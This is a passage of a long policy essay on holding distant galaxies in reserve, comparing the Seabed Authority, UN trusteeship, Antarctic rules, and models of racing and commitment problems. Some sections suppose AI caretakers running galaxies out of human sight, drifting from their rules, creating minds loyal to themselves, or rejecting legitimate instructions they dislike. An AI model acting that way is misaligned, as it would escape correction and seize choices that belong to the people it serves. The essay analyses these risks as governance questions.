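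The method is like two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. It works only if the chooser can tell which piece is better. The Authority relies on data from the applicants, and the applicants' methods differ widely. They took samples every 10 to 15 kilometres in some areas and up to 100 kilometres apart in others. The Authority concluded that the data were not good enough to classify the resources properly.

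Suppose an applicant divides an area into halves worth 60 and 40, but the data make the worse half look as good or better. An applicant who can steer the Authority towards the worse half keeps the one worth 60. If the Authority tossed a coin instead, the applicant would get 50 on average, wherever the applicant drew the line. A holder that knows less than its applicants should therefore choose at random.

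Applicants avoid giving up areas when they can. For two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, they may offer the Enterprise a share in a future joint venture instead of an area. Every sulphide applicant has done so, and only one of the four crust contractors, a Russian ministry, contributed an area. A reserve that depends on voluntary contributions will probably receive mostly promises of future benefits rather than areas it can hold.

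The Authority's records are also less reliable than a holder's should be. Contractors have contributed 1,390,549 square kilometres of nodule areas, and the Authority has given 502,411 of these to contractors with developing-country sponsors, which should leave 888,138. The same brief puts the remainder at 839,218 in one place and 963,119 in another, a difference nearly the size of Greece. This discrepancy arose in a site bank that is a few decades old and had accepted only 12 nodule areas. Keeping track of billions of galaxies for a thousand years would take much better records.

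Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica have sponsored the contractors that received reserved areas. Jaeckel et al. (2016) note that the rules don't define a "developing State", which let Singapore and China apply. Those two countries' contractors hold 26% of the area given out. Part of China's share came from an area that another Chinese organisation had contributed to the reserve. A holder that keeps galaxies for "future generations" or "digital minds" would need to define those terms before anyone had a reason to interpret them too broadly.

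The voting rules favour release. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* requires the Council to approve a plan that the Commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of the Council's voting groups, reject it. If the Council doesn't decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. Three of the voting groups have only four members each, so two countries in one of those groups could force through a plan that the other 34 members of the Council opposed.

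The same agreement lets a country that wants to mine demand that the Council finish its mining rules within two years. Nauru did this in June 2021, and the Council missed the deadline. Some lawyers think the Authority must now consider applications even without rules. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, calls this reading highly contested and reports that the Authority has approved no commercial mining contract on that basis. In July 2026 the Council delayed the rules again and extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. So the reserve has stayed closed to mining mainly because the members can't agree on how to open it. Some would-be miners have tried to bypass the Authority.

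Even the reservation can lapse. If the Enterprise doesn't apply to use a reserved area within 15 years, the contractor that contributed it may apply to take it back, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years don't begin until the Enterprise operates independently of the Authority's staff, which it had not done in the Authority's first three decades.

Yap, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *Four Alternative Scenarios of Commons in Space*, add that many researchers consider the Authority's monitoring and enforcement inadequate and worry that mining companies have too much influence over it. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, nevertheless leans towards the seabed model for mining asteroids and the Moon. She also considers giving each country mining rights that it can sell, much as the International Telecommunication Union assigns satellite orbits, but thinks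 this could strengthen national ownership of something that should belong to everyone. If such rights covered galaxies, poor countries might also sell theirs cheaply.

The Authority is therefore a good model for choosing what to reserve, but a bad one for deciding when to release it. A holder could copy the paired areas but reverse the voting rule, so that a release would require the approval of a large majority.

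### Trusteeship

The UN trusteeship system was designed to end. After the Second World War, trustee countries administered eleven territories, most of them former colonies of the defeated powers, and promised to prepare them for self-government or independence. A Trusteeship Council, divided equally between countries that administered trust territories and countries that did not, supervised the trustees. It could demand annual reports, send visiting missions and hear petitions from the inhabitants.

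All eleven UN trust territories became independent or joined an independent neighbour. The last was Palau in 1994, 48 years after the first trusteeship agreements. Trusteeship is the only model that has released everything it held, probably because the people waiting for release were alive, organised and impatient.

The trustees treated some of what they held as their own. Australia, which administered Nauru on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, oversaw phosphate mining that stripped about a third of the island before independence in 1968. Nauru later sued, and Australia settled in 1993 for 107 million Australian dollars. The United States tested dozens of nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while it was their trustee. The islanders petitioned the Trusteeship Council in 1954 to stop the tests, but the Council couldn't order the United States to stop, and the tests went on until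 1958.

A trustee for galaxies would face even less resistance, because people who don't exist yet can't petition or sue. An official advocate could act for them, with the right to see all records, challenge a release in court and perhaps delay it for some years. But no one could check whether the advocate really represented future people, so giving the post a permanent veto would be risky.

The UN Trusteeship Council suspended its work in 1994 but still formally exists, and several people have proposed new jobs for it. In 1997 Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, suggested that it could oversee the global environment and common areas, including the oceans, the atmosphere and outer space. The 2005 World Summit recommended abolishing it, but in 2021 a later secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested that it could deliberate on behalf of future generations.

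Giving the Trusteeship Council a new purpose would require amending the UN Charter. Two-thirds of the UN's 193 members (129 countries) would have to ratify the amendment, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any of those five could block it. They are also the Trusteeship Council's only remaining members, and they include the countries most likely to have probes to launch. An unreformed Council would therefore be a very poor holder for the reserve.

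### Rules that people could adopt now

MacAskill's proposals in his Forethought essay need no new institution. His clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system could also cover ownership of anything there. A milder version would allow journeys that others could verify were for science and not for acquiring resources. He argues that small wording choices can matter a great deal later. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which makes the rest of the universe seem like an afterthought.

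Drafters might word such a clause carelessly, since nobody plans to leave the solar system soon. "International agreement" could mean an agreement between two friendly countries, so the clause should state how many countries have to consent. A treaty would also be more durable than a national law, which a parliament can repeal by an ordinary vote.

The exception for science is the weakest part. A self-replicating probe sent to study a star can later mine it, and so can all its descendants. Countries can also do research in Antarctica for strategic reasons. OSW reports that Chinese research facilities in the region play an important role in China's rivalry with the United States in space. Limiting the exception to probes that can't copy themselves would be much safer.

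Companies may accept restrictions that begin only at a threshold, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or MacAskill's 1% figure for the space economy, because these would not affect them until they are rich. But the threshold needs a careful definition. Common estimates put today's space economy at roughly $600 billion a year, already about 0.5% of world output, and most of that is satellite services for people on Earth. The restrictions could begin before anyone has mined an asteroid if broadcasting and navigation count, but they are a long way off if only materials and energy from space do.

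Laws and institutions that expire unless people renew them could have a limit of 19 years, as Jefferson proposed. He called enforcing a law for longer "an act of force and not of right". He took the number from mortality tables, which showed that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead about 19 years later. After that, the law would no longer have the consent of a living majority. His reasoning would allow much longer terms if people stopped dying of old age, because the founders of a reserve could then remain a majority for thousands of years. A fixed number of years is therefore safer for latecomers than a rule based on deaths.

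MacAskill notes that the interim agreements of Intelsat, the satellite network, helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Those countries had good reason to hesitate, since the American member, Comsat, started with about 61% of the votes. Countries that would never have accepted American control permanently could accept it for a few years, and the permanent agreements then limited any member to 40% of the votes.

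Intelsat also shows that member governments can privatize an institution after its founders lose interest, as they did in 2001. That may have been sensible for a telephone and television network, but privatizing the holder of a reserve would give the reserved galaxies to its shareholders.

### When the holder expires

Jefferson sent his proposal to James Madison, who replied that a government that lapsed on a fixed date risked leaving nobody in charge, and that property would lose value as the date approached. Both objections apply to a reserve. If the ban on claims expires with the holder, anyone may then take the galaxies, and would-be claimants will spend the last few years of the ban preparing to get there first.

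The danger adds up over repeated renewals. Suppose a reserve needs renewal every 20 years and each attempt has a 95% chance of success. Its chance of surviving the 50 renewals needed to last a thousand years would be 8% (0.95^50), equivalent to an annual risk of loss of about 0.26%. To get the annual risk down to 0.1%, the figure used earlier as an illustration, each renewal would need a 98% chance of success (0.999^20).

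A permanent holder may outlast some of its members. The Madrid Protocol gives a special role to 26 named countries, and one of them, the Soviet Union, dissolved less than three months after the protocol's adoption. Russia took its place. But if each of 26 countries had a 0.1% chance per year of disappearing without a successor, there would be a 93% chance of losing at least one within a century (1 − 0.999^2,600). If a release required the agreement of all 26, that loss would lock in the reserve by accident. It would be better to require the agreement of a share of whichever members exist at the time.

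Most of the conflict disappears if the ban and the holder have separate lifetimes. The ban on claims could last until people replace it with new rules, as the mining ban does under the *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*. The holder's authority to release tranches would expire every 20 years. If it was not renewed, nobody could release anything until the members agreed on a new holder. A 50-year gap would put only about 180 galaxies out of reach (20 billion × 50 ÷ 5.5 billion).

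Under this arrangement, the owners of the fastest probes also no longer gain from voting against renewal. The reserve stays shut after a lapse, so people who want more galaxies need a working holder and have a reason to renew it.

The reserve would still need protection during the gap. The founders should name a caretaker in advance that could keep the records and refuse claims but not release anything. The caretaker might obstruct the talks on a new holder to prolong its own role. That would be less harmful than a free-for-all, though after several centuries it could amount to the permanent standstill that Hanson fears.

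### Who can open the reserve

| Model | Who can release | Who can block a release | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic mining ban, after 2048 | A conference majority with 20 of the 26 original voters, then three-quarters of current voters with all 26 | Seven of the 26 at the conference, or any one of them at ratification, though others may then leave | The ban continues |
| Moon Agreement | Its parties, by creating a regime | Any country, for itself, by not joining | No one who has joined may own resources in place, and no regime exists |
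| Seabed Authority | The Council, on the Commission's recommendation | Two-thirds of the Council, with a majority in every voting group | A recommended plan counts as approved |
| UN trusteeship | The UN and the administering country together | The administering country | The trustee stays in charge |
| Clause on travel beyond the solar system | The countries whose consent the clause requires | Enough of those countries to withhold consent | Travel and claims remain forbidden |
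| Institution that expires | Its members, while it lasts | Enough members to defeat a vote | The institution lapses, and its rules decide whether the reserve opens or stays shut |

Every entry in the table depends on countries obeying the rules they have signed. Yap and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which an enforcement mechanism was one of the few features that made international treaties succeed, and add that most treaties lack a credible one. Inspectors can fly to Antarctica within days but would need at least 50 million years to reach the Virgo cluster, so a holder that wants to enforce rules there must have machines in place, perhaps with AI systems as guardians, before the first claimant arrives.

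## Settling space in trust before anyone owns it

A holder that wants machines in a distant galaxy before the first claimant arrives could settle the galaxy in trust by launching probes now and letting people choose its owners later. Because the probes travel while people deliberate, delaying the choice of owners doesn't put galaxies out of reach or give rival civilisations a head start.

### Where the idea comes from

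Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan. The closest thing grew out of a post about AI, *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (Christiano, 2021). Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who compete for influence before either has worked out what to do with it. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but then they would have to halt any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage. Christiano suggests that they leave the competition to AI systems, which would make money, fight wars and keep Alice and Bob safe. Once the two knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the influence gathered for them.

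A reader of the post asked how this would work in space, where competition rewards whoever launches first and the ships soon get too far apart for their owners to deliberate together. The reader suggested, among other things, sending the ships ahead and transmitting the decision later. Each ship would obey only instructions signed with a secret code, which people would use once they had finished bargaining. But the reader noted that rivals may be unable to verify how one another's ships would respond to a message. A power that built its own ships could give them a second code that only it knew, so the parties would probably have to build the fleet together.

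Christiano replied that instructions could probably overtake the ships. But he expects strong global coordination before anyone settles space, and doubts that people will use the scheme. Forethought's nightwatchman proposal would similarly let legitimate authorities update the rules that the overseers enforce.

### A budget for travel and messages

Olson treats the farthest distance that light can ever cover, 16.6 billion light-years on a map of present distances, as a budget. Anything that takes time uses up the distance that light could have covered in that time. A trip to a galaxy at distance *R*, at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, uses *R* ÷ *v*. Each message between the new settlement and home then uses *R*. If the budget runs out after exactly *n* one-way messages,

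R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light-years

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light leaving Earth today can only ever reach places that are now within about 16.6 billion light-years. While settlers travel at 90% of the speed of light to a galaxy 5 billion light-years away, light would cover 5.6 billion of those light-years. The remaining 11 billion are enough for the settlers to report home and get a reply, but not to answer it. For a galaxy 8 billion light-years away, the trip uses 8.9 billion and leaves 7.7 billion, so the settlers can get there but their report will never reach home.

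Solving the equation for *R* gives the greatest distance at which *n* messages are possible, 16.6*v* ÷ (1 + *nv*) billion light-years. The outermost settlement is at 16.6*v*, so the share of the final volume that can exchange *n* messages with home is

1 ÷ (1 + nv)³

If settlers expand at about 0.26 times the speed of light, half of the final volume can send even one message home. This is the speed *v*, as a fraction of the speed of light, at which (1 + *v*)³ = 2. At higher speeds, most of the volume can never signal home, and the share that can't rises toward seven eighths as *v* approaches 1.

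| Speed of settlement | Can report home | Can also get a reply | Can also answer the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 75% | 58% | 46% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% | 18% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| 90% | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| 99% | 13% | 4% | 2% |

Slower travel raises these percentages only because it reduces the total number of galaxies settlers can reach. The number from which settlers could report home also falls, from about 2.1 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies at 90% of the speed of light to about 740 million at half the speed of light.

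The formula assumes that the edge of the settled region advances at a constant speed, although a single coasting craft would slow down. Olson justifies this assumption with simulations in which each settled galaxy launches new craft towards its neighbours. These hops produce a nearly constant average speed over a wide range of speeds and distances.

Settlers in nearby galaxies could exchange far more messages with home. Those in NGC 300, which Olson identifies as the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, could exchange about 2,770 before the expansion of the universe cut off contact. Settlers in the Virgo cluster could exchange about 330 (16,600 ÷ 50, minus one for the trip). Expansion puts no limit on messages within the Local Group, because gravity holds its galaxies together.

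### How long the decision can wait

Olson does not work out when instructions to the settlers would have to leave, but his budget also answers that question. Waiting uses the budget just as travel does. If people wait before sending a message at the speed of light, it can still reach the outermost settlement as long as the wait uses no more than

(1 − v) × 16.6 billion light-years

That is about 1.7 billion years at 90% of the speed of light and 170 million at 99%. The expansion of space during the wait raises the longer figure to nearly 1.8 billion. In practice, people would have to send the message earlier. Ord notes that today's television broadcasts will eventually approach the edge of the reachable universe, but they may be too thinly spread and stretched for anyone there to detect. A message to the outermost settlements would need an enormously powerful and well-aimed transmitter.

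Instructions have an earlier deadline if they are to arrive no later than the settlers. The settlers take *R* ÷ *v* and the message takes *R*, so the message can leave up to *R*(1/*v* − 1) after them:

| Destination | Distance in light-years | Time to decide at 90% of light speed | Time to decide at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star | 4.2 | About half a year | 16 days |
| Far side of the Milky Way | 100,000 | 11,000 years | 1,000 years |
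| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| Virgo cluster | 50 million | 5.6 million years | 500,000 years |

Instructions must reach the outermost settlement by the time the settlers do, or they will never reach it. Instructions to any closer settlement could miss that deadline and still arrive later.

The same formula gives the distance beyond which settlers would not have to wait for a decision. At 90% of the speed of light, that distance is nine light-years for every year of deliberation, so a century of deliberation would delay only settlers within 900 light-years. If people had already divided the nearest 1,000 light-years, as one proposal for a first allocation suggests, no part of the reserve would stand idle with a century of deliberation. A thousand years of deliberation would cause delays out to 9,000 light-years, which still covers only part of the Milky Way.

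The amount of thinking that fits into the interval depends on who does it. Christiano suggests that digital minds might deliberate about a million times faster than biological humans. The half-year available for the nearest star would then allow around 470,000 years of thought. If biological humans deliberated instead and needed 30 years, about a generation, settlers within 270 light-years would have to wait for the decision.

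If instructions arrive after the first probe, the delay might do little harm. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) estimates that probes would need from a few million to tens of millions of years to build industry throughout a galaxy. Most of Andromeda would therefore still be untouched if instructions arrived 100,000 years after the first probe.

A few people have suggested deliberately launching slow probes, so that the senders could overtake them with faster ones if they changed their minds. The obvious objection is that anyone who can already build the faster probe should send it in the first place. But a faster probe invented after the launch would give people at home a second way to intervene. Guards travelling at 99% of the speed of light could leave for Andromeda up to 250,000 years after settlers travelling at 90% and still get there first (2.5 million × (1/0.9 −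 1/0.99)). They could then take control without relying on the settlers to obey a message.

### Galaxies that never report back

If probes traveled at 90% of the speed of light, all the galaxies they settled could receive instructions from home, but 85% of those galaxies could never send anything back. People at home could not find out whether the probes in that 85% had obeyed or even survived.

They would also have to write the instructions without knowing what the probes would find. People aiming at a galaxy 10 billion light-years away see it as it was billions of years ago, and the probe will take more than 11 billion years to get there. *Preliminary Notes* concludes that senders could aim only at a region where they predict matter will be, and that the probe would have to pick its own destination as it got closer. An order such as "this galaxy belongs to Nigeria" might have no clear meaning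 by the time the probe arrived, so the instructions would have to be general rules that the probe could apply to whatever was there.

The communication limit also restricts what people could do with the space they own, because output from most of the reserve could never be sent to Earth. This rules out, for most of the reserve, a use suggested in *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, which argues that nearly everyone could find a use for their share of space, even if they only mined it and sent the output to Earth. *Preliminary Notes* considers turning matter into beams of energy and sending them to Earth, and guesses that this would be worthwhile only within about 5 billion light-years. Galaxies within that distance contain 1% to 8% of the energy that people could reach.

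A galaxy too distant to ever send a signal home can benefit only someone who goes there, sends a copy of themselves, or cares about what happens there. Olson cites Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that wants resources only to protect its home planet. It would gain nothing from such galaxies. Olson compares settlements in them to great-great-grandchildren, whom people care about without expecting to meet. For 85% of the reserve, the later decision would mostly be about who should live there and by what rules, since no income could flow back to owners on Earth.

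Each party to the agreement could still check compliance on the spot by putting a delegate on every probe, such as a copy of an AI system it already trusts. The delegates could also watch one another. No one at home would ever see their reports, but it would be harder for a probe to ignore its instructions if several rival delegates had to agree.

### What the caretaker may do

The caretaker is the AI system that runs a region until its owners take over. It has to build at least the telescopes, workshops and defences that any occupying probe needs. It would probably also need to spread through the galaxy, because a single outpost can't protect 100 billion stars. Most of this work would be useful to any owner, so doing it early leaves most decisions about the region's use open.

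Energy is different, because the caretaker can choose how much to collect before anyone has decided what it is for. It could gather starlight, or take stars apart so that they stop burning. *Preliminary Notes* describes a more drastic method, feeding the matter to spinning black holes and capturing the radiation. This might turn 30% to 40% of the mass into energy, whereas stars turn only about 0.1% of theirs into light. By these figures, a caretaker that let every star burn out would waste about 0.3% of what the owners could eventually extract (0.1 ÷ 35).

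With so little at stake, a caretaker should leave nearly all the stars alone. Future owners may want to live around them or keep some as they are. Owners could still choose to feed stars to black holes later, but that can't be undone. The caretaker could collect the light of a few stars for its own needs and store any surplus energy in a form that suits many uses.

Some galaxies may already have inhabitants. A caretaker could destroy a young civilisation, or a planet where one might arise, just by mining nearby. The instructions should exclude such systems from the trust, since the people who launched the probes never had a good claim to them.

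### Why creating minds may settle ownership

A caretaker with energy and computers could also create people, and there are good reasons to let it. The reader who suggested coded instructions also proposed sending digital copies of human minds with each ship, to deliberate on arrival or work out what bargain people on Earth would have made. That way, minds that knew what was there would make the decision.

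Copies of all 8 billion people alive today would be easy to carry. Olson notes that estimates of the information in a human brain are often in the hundreds of terabytes, and that DNA can already store hundreds of petabytes per gram. At roughly 1,000 brains per gram, the copies would weigh about 8 tonnes, though the brain estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

But once the caretaker runs these minds, the galaxy has residents. Suppose it starts with 1,000 people and their number grows by 1% a year. After about 1,600 years there are 10 billion (1,000 × 1.01^1,620). If a message then arrives that gives the galaxy to a family on Earth, the caretaker has to either treat 10 billion people as the family's tenants or evict them. By Locke's rule, the residents would have a better claim than the family because they had worked the land. The UN's trust territories also went to the people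 who lived in them, and few would now defend any other outcome.

Letting a caretaker create minds is therefore close to letting it choose the owners, and it could choose ones who agree with it. Commenters on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* worry that people will secretly shape their offspring to be loyal. Its author replies that forcing loyalty on offspring would probably violate the universal rights in *AI 2040*. But a caretaker that can never send messages home from its galaxy could violate those rights without anyone on Earth finding out.

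The safest rule would be to carry minds in storage and run none until valid instructions arrive. People who share Bostrom's view of unused starlight might object that this keeps a galaxy empty when it could be full of happy lives. But at 90% of the speed of light, a thousand years of deliberation would end before any probe had travelled more than 900 light-years, so the rule would not prevent any lives in nearly all of the reserve. A compromise would be to allow residents but fix their share in advance, perhaps as the stars nearest to where they live, so that the rest could still be allocated later.

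The AI caretakers may themselves be minds with interests. Filling a large galaxy would take more than 100 billion of them, each guarding its star for perhaps millions of years. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system has experiences. If the caretakers do, making even one copy would violate a trust that forbids creating minds.

### When the first instructions are the last

Finnveden and colleagues propose methods for preserving an institution's goals that would keep the institution running until something outside stopped it or it stopped in accordance with its own values. A caretaker institution could therefore have the goal of guarding a galaxy and then handing it over. But the same methods would preserve a badly written goal just as well.

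Probes could also lose the rule against using the stars through copying errors. After the 37 rounds of copying that would fill a large galaxy, the average probe has 18 or 19 copyings in its ancestry. If one copying in a million lost the rule, about 2.5 million of the 140 billion probes would no longer follow it. Those probes would also have an advantage, because they could use resources that the others left alone. Olson sees it as a strength of expansion that it can continue even if values drift, as long as each settled galaxy finds its own reason to settle the next. For a trust this is a problem, because probes could keep expanding after they had stopped following the rule.

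Error correction should make such failures far rarer. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest asking many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge each decision separately and following the majority. This would cancel out random drift, but not an error that all the systems shared. Machines that copy themselves exactly may also be hard to build. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026) argues that living things replicate easily only because they tolerate errors, failed offspring and immense delays. Someone who launched machines like that would start a biosphere and have no control over what it became. If error-tolerant replicators are easier to make than exact ones, someone who uses them could settle space before a trust does.

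The physical savings are small compared with these dangers. Even if civilisations are fairly crowded, launching in trust instead of waiting at home for a thousand years would save perhaps one part in 130,000 of our territory (1,000 ÷ 130 million), nearly all of which rivals would otherwise take. If permanently bad instructions would make the reserve worthless, an early launch would be a mistake if it raised the chance of such instructions by more than 1 in 130,000. Nobody could honestly claim to be that confident in the first version of a system that must run unsupervised for billions of years.

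In the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano guesses that the future will lose about 10% of its potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could have avoided. He thinks the main cause would be the ability to lock in a poor view. Wei Dai guesses that the loss from all failures of deliberation will be above 50%. If launching early increased that loss by even 0.1 percentage points, the damage would be 130 times the saving (0.1% × 130,000).

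A better reason to launch early is political, since probes already in place might make the reserve harder to seize. Suppose they would halve an annual risk of loss of 0.1%. The reserve's chance of surviving a thousand years would rise from 37% to 61%, so launching early would be worthwhile even with up to a 39% chance that the probes' instructions were permanently bad (1 − 0.37 ÷ 0.61). The case for a trust therefore depends mainly on whether the probes would provide this protection, and hardly at all on the galaxies that would recede out of reach during a delay.

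A short delay would lose only the galaxies near the edge of the reachable universe, and if their caretakers went wrong, nobody at home could ever learn of it. Some people would therefore rather think for a million years before launching, which would forfeit 0.018% of the reachable galaxies. Others would prefer a galaxy run on the morals of the ancient Greeks to one that nobody ever reached. A cautious trust could start with the Local Group, where people at home could keep checking on the caretakers and correcting them for as long as both sides last, and leave the other galaxies until people had seen how the caretakers behaved.

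Even there, the caretaker needs a default in case no valid instructions come. It could guard the stars forever, wake the stored minds after a set time, or divide the region by a rule fixed at launch. If the holder at home has a 0.1% chance each year of failing or losing control, it will probably do so before a thousand-year deliberation ends. If it simply stops sending instructions, the caretaker's default will determine what happens to the region.

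If someone captures the holder instead, the captor can send the instructions. Christiano's main worry about the scheme was that people abroad would be vulnerable if those at home were compromised. A caretaker that obeyed any correctly signed message would give the reserve to whoever stole the code. One that first judged whether the message came from a legitimate process would be safer against thieves, but it could reject an honest decision that it disliked.

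## Why reserves attract seizure and what happened to reserves on Earth

People can take a reserve by reaching it first, by gaining control of its holder, or by growing strong enough to break the agreement that protects it. Economists and political scientists have studied these dangers for land, oil and territory, and several reserves on Earth have faced them.

### Racing to be first

When an unowned resource goes to whoever arrives first, people arrive too early. In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, Haddock imagines a farmer whose labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On a vacant plot in the West, they would earn an amount that rises by 10 each year and reaches 200 in year *t*. The farmer should move in year *t*. But if the plot belongs to its first occupant, a rival will move a year sooner, and another rival a year before that.

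At 10% interest, the extra earnings after year *t* are worth 1,100 in year *t*:

10 ÷ 1.1 + 20 ÷ 1.1² + 30 ÷ 1.1³ + … = 1,100

A farmer who moves ten years early gives up 100 in the first year, 90 in the second, and so on. With interest, these losses also come to 1,100:

100 × 1.1^10 + 90 × 1.1^9 + … + 10 × 1.1 = 1,100

Competition therefore brings the move forward by ten years, and the whole gain from farming the plot disappears.

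Lower travel costs don't necessarily make a race for land less wasteful. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* examines more than 73,000 claims from five land rushes and a lottery, and finds that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper. Cheaper probes could likewise speed up a race for galaxies.

Claimants can also waste the gain from a resource by competing for the legal right to it. Anderson and Hill (1981), in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, describe how Britain licensed North Sea oil exploration in the 1960s. The ministry rejected a formal auction and favoured companies that promised more drilling. When a plan looked too modest, the minister insisted on a bigger one, and the final programmes came to at least £80 million. Anderson and Hill suspect much of this work was premature or unnecessary. A holder that gave galaxies to whoever promised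 to develop them fastest would encourage the same kind of waste.

Haddock's preferred remedy is for a government to claim the land before anyone arrives and auction it when it becomes useful. Bidders then pay for the future gains, so they have no reason to come early. A reserve with a strong holder could work the same way.

However, Haddock thinks courts should usually uphold an established title even if the owner won it wastefully, because nobody can recover what was wasted. If people expect such an amnesty, they have more reason to trespass. American preemption laws rewarded trespassers this way in the nineteenth century. According to *The Distributive Politics of Squatters' Rights*, these laws gave people who had occupied government land legal title, typically to 160 acres.

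### Burning the cosmic commons

The same competition could continue from star to star. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who send out "seeds". The seeds land at stars or other "oases", build colonies and launch more seeds. In the model, each oasis belongs to the first seed to land there, colonies differ in what they value, and nobody coordinates them.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and two of them start new colonies. One would be enough to continue the expansion, so some settlers will launch sooner or fly faster and accept more losses. Their descendants pull ahead and take the next oases. The process stops when only one seed in 1,000 survives, because there are no extra survivors left to give up for speed. At the frontier, all the growth at each oasis goes into replacing the seeds that die on the way.

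Competition also makes tougher seeds extremely valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the loss rate per light-year raises survival to one in a million, the square root of one in a trillion. Settlers would then spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

In Hanson's model, the settlers use up resources that support rapid growth and skip projects that take too long, such as collecting most of a star's light. He compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. A reserve in their path could therefore keep most of its stars but lose the asteroids and other materials that are easiest to use. Its later owners would also have to deal with any settlers who stayed behind, though most would hurry to catch up with the frontier.

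The model depends on a long series of generations. If people can launch probes at every galaxy directly from the solar system, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, the fastest settlers have fewer generations in which to take over. But a direct race could still be wasteful. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a probe at 99.9% of the speed of light would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about 9 million years before one at 99%, but it would need about 3.5 times as much energy. Whoever sent the faster probe would get there first, even though the extra speed would add little to the distance that people can reach.

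Hanson leaves property rights and coordination between colonies for later research. In a later chapter on the same subject, Hanson (2008) argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or weapons that favour defence could stop competition from producing a future that almost nobody would choose. If each had an even chance of arising when the others did not, the chance of having none would be 12.5% (0.5³). Any one might protect a reserve, but a world government would also be an attractive target for capture.

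### Capturing the holder

A strong holder can end the race to reach the reserve, but rivals may then race to control the holder. Haddock similarly argues that if a government can enrich itself by claiming unowned resources, other governments will compete to claim them first.

Rivals can capture a holder without an army if its officials have little stake in the reserve. Leeson and Harris (2018), in *Wealth-destroying private property rights*, compare officials who gain when the community's property gains value with officials who do not. A council of elders that receives part of its community's income will divide common land only if the community as a whole benefits. Salaried officials may divide it even if the community ends up poorer, because they can collect bribes for the best plots or win bigger budgets for their agencies.

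Letting everyone vote doesn't solve the problem. If 51 people each gain 1 from dividing a reserve and 49 each lose 2, the division passes and the group has a net loss of 47. In a vote on galaxies, many of the losers would be people who don't exist yet.

Giving the officials a stake creates a different problem. Anderson and Hill describe claims clubs, in which settlers on the American frontier registered one another's land before the government did. The members kept whatever they saved, so they avoided wasteful rules such as compulsory improvements. But the clubs served people who were already taking land. If claimants ran the reserve's holder, it would probably be efficient at giving the reserve to its own members, while disinterested officials would be cheaper to bribe.

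### When growing power makes promises worthless

Even powers that sincerely agree on a reserve may be unable to trust each other. The political scientist James Fearon explained this difficulty, which he called a commitment problem, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A country may fight even though a peaceful bargain would leave both sides better off, because it expects its rival to grow stronger and demand a new bargain. This can happen even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

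Suppose that a strong power and a rising one agree to wait 20 years and then divide a reserve, with 75% going to the strong power and 25% to the rising one. If they fought today, the strong power would have a 90% chance of winning everything. If they fought in 20 years, the rising power would have a 90% chance. In either war, each side would suffer losses equal to 20% of the reserve's value.

| | Strong power | Rising power |
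|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 75% | 25% |
| War today | 70% (90 − 20) | −10% (10 − 20) |
| War in 20 years | −10% | 70% |

Both powers prefer the agreement to a war today. But in 20 years the rising power could expect 70% from a war, so it would no longer accept 25%. The strong power could then get at most 30%. If it foresees this, it will fight today for an expected 70%.

Any compensation the rising power gave its rival in advance would have to come from the first allocation, because nobody can use distant galaxies yet. Giving up enough of that allocation might stop the power's rise.

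Commitment problems are worst when power shifts quickly. A temporary agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources would limit how far one power could pull ahead. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill is fairly optimistic about agreements to slow growth, because rivals can watch each other and respond to cheating in the next round. Rivals lose that protection if one successful breach makes the cheater too powerful to punish.

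### Why the first owners are the likeliest to encroach

The owners of the solar system would be best able to take the reserve. The launches to every reachable galaxy that Armstrong and Sandberg describe would use six hours of the Sun's output, so someone who owned 1% of that output could power them in 25 days.

Early owners would also have a strong motive to seize the reserve once their own share was full. Hanson finds that, under several conditions, settlers should wait to launch until growth at home slows. If early owners behaved similarly, the reserve might seem safe during decades of rapid growth and then come under pressure from all of them at about the same time. Owners near its border could begin by taking a few asteroids and calling the work research or defence.

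The first owners would also have reasons to protect the reserve, because they would have the most to lose from a war and each would want to stop the others from expanding. The greatest danger would therefore probably come from an owner who was pulling ahead and no longer needed the others to hold back.

### The reserved seabed

The International Seabed Authority's reserved areas were meant for poorer countries, but the rules allowed The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, to gain access to some of them through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor.

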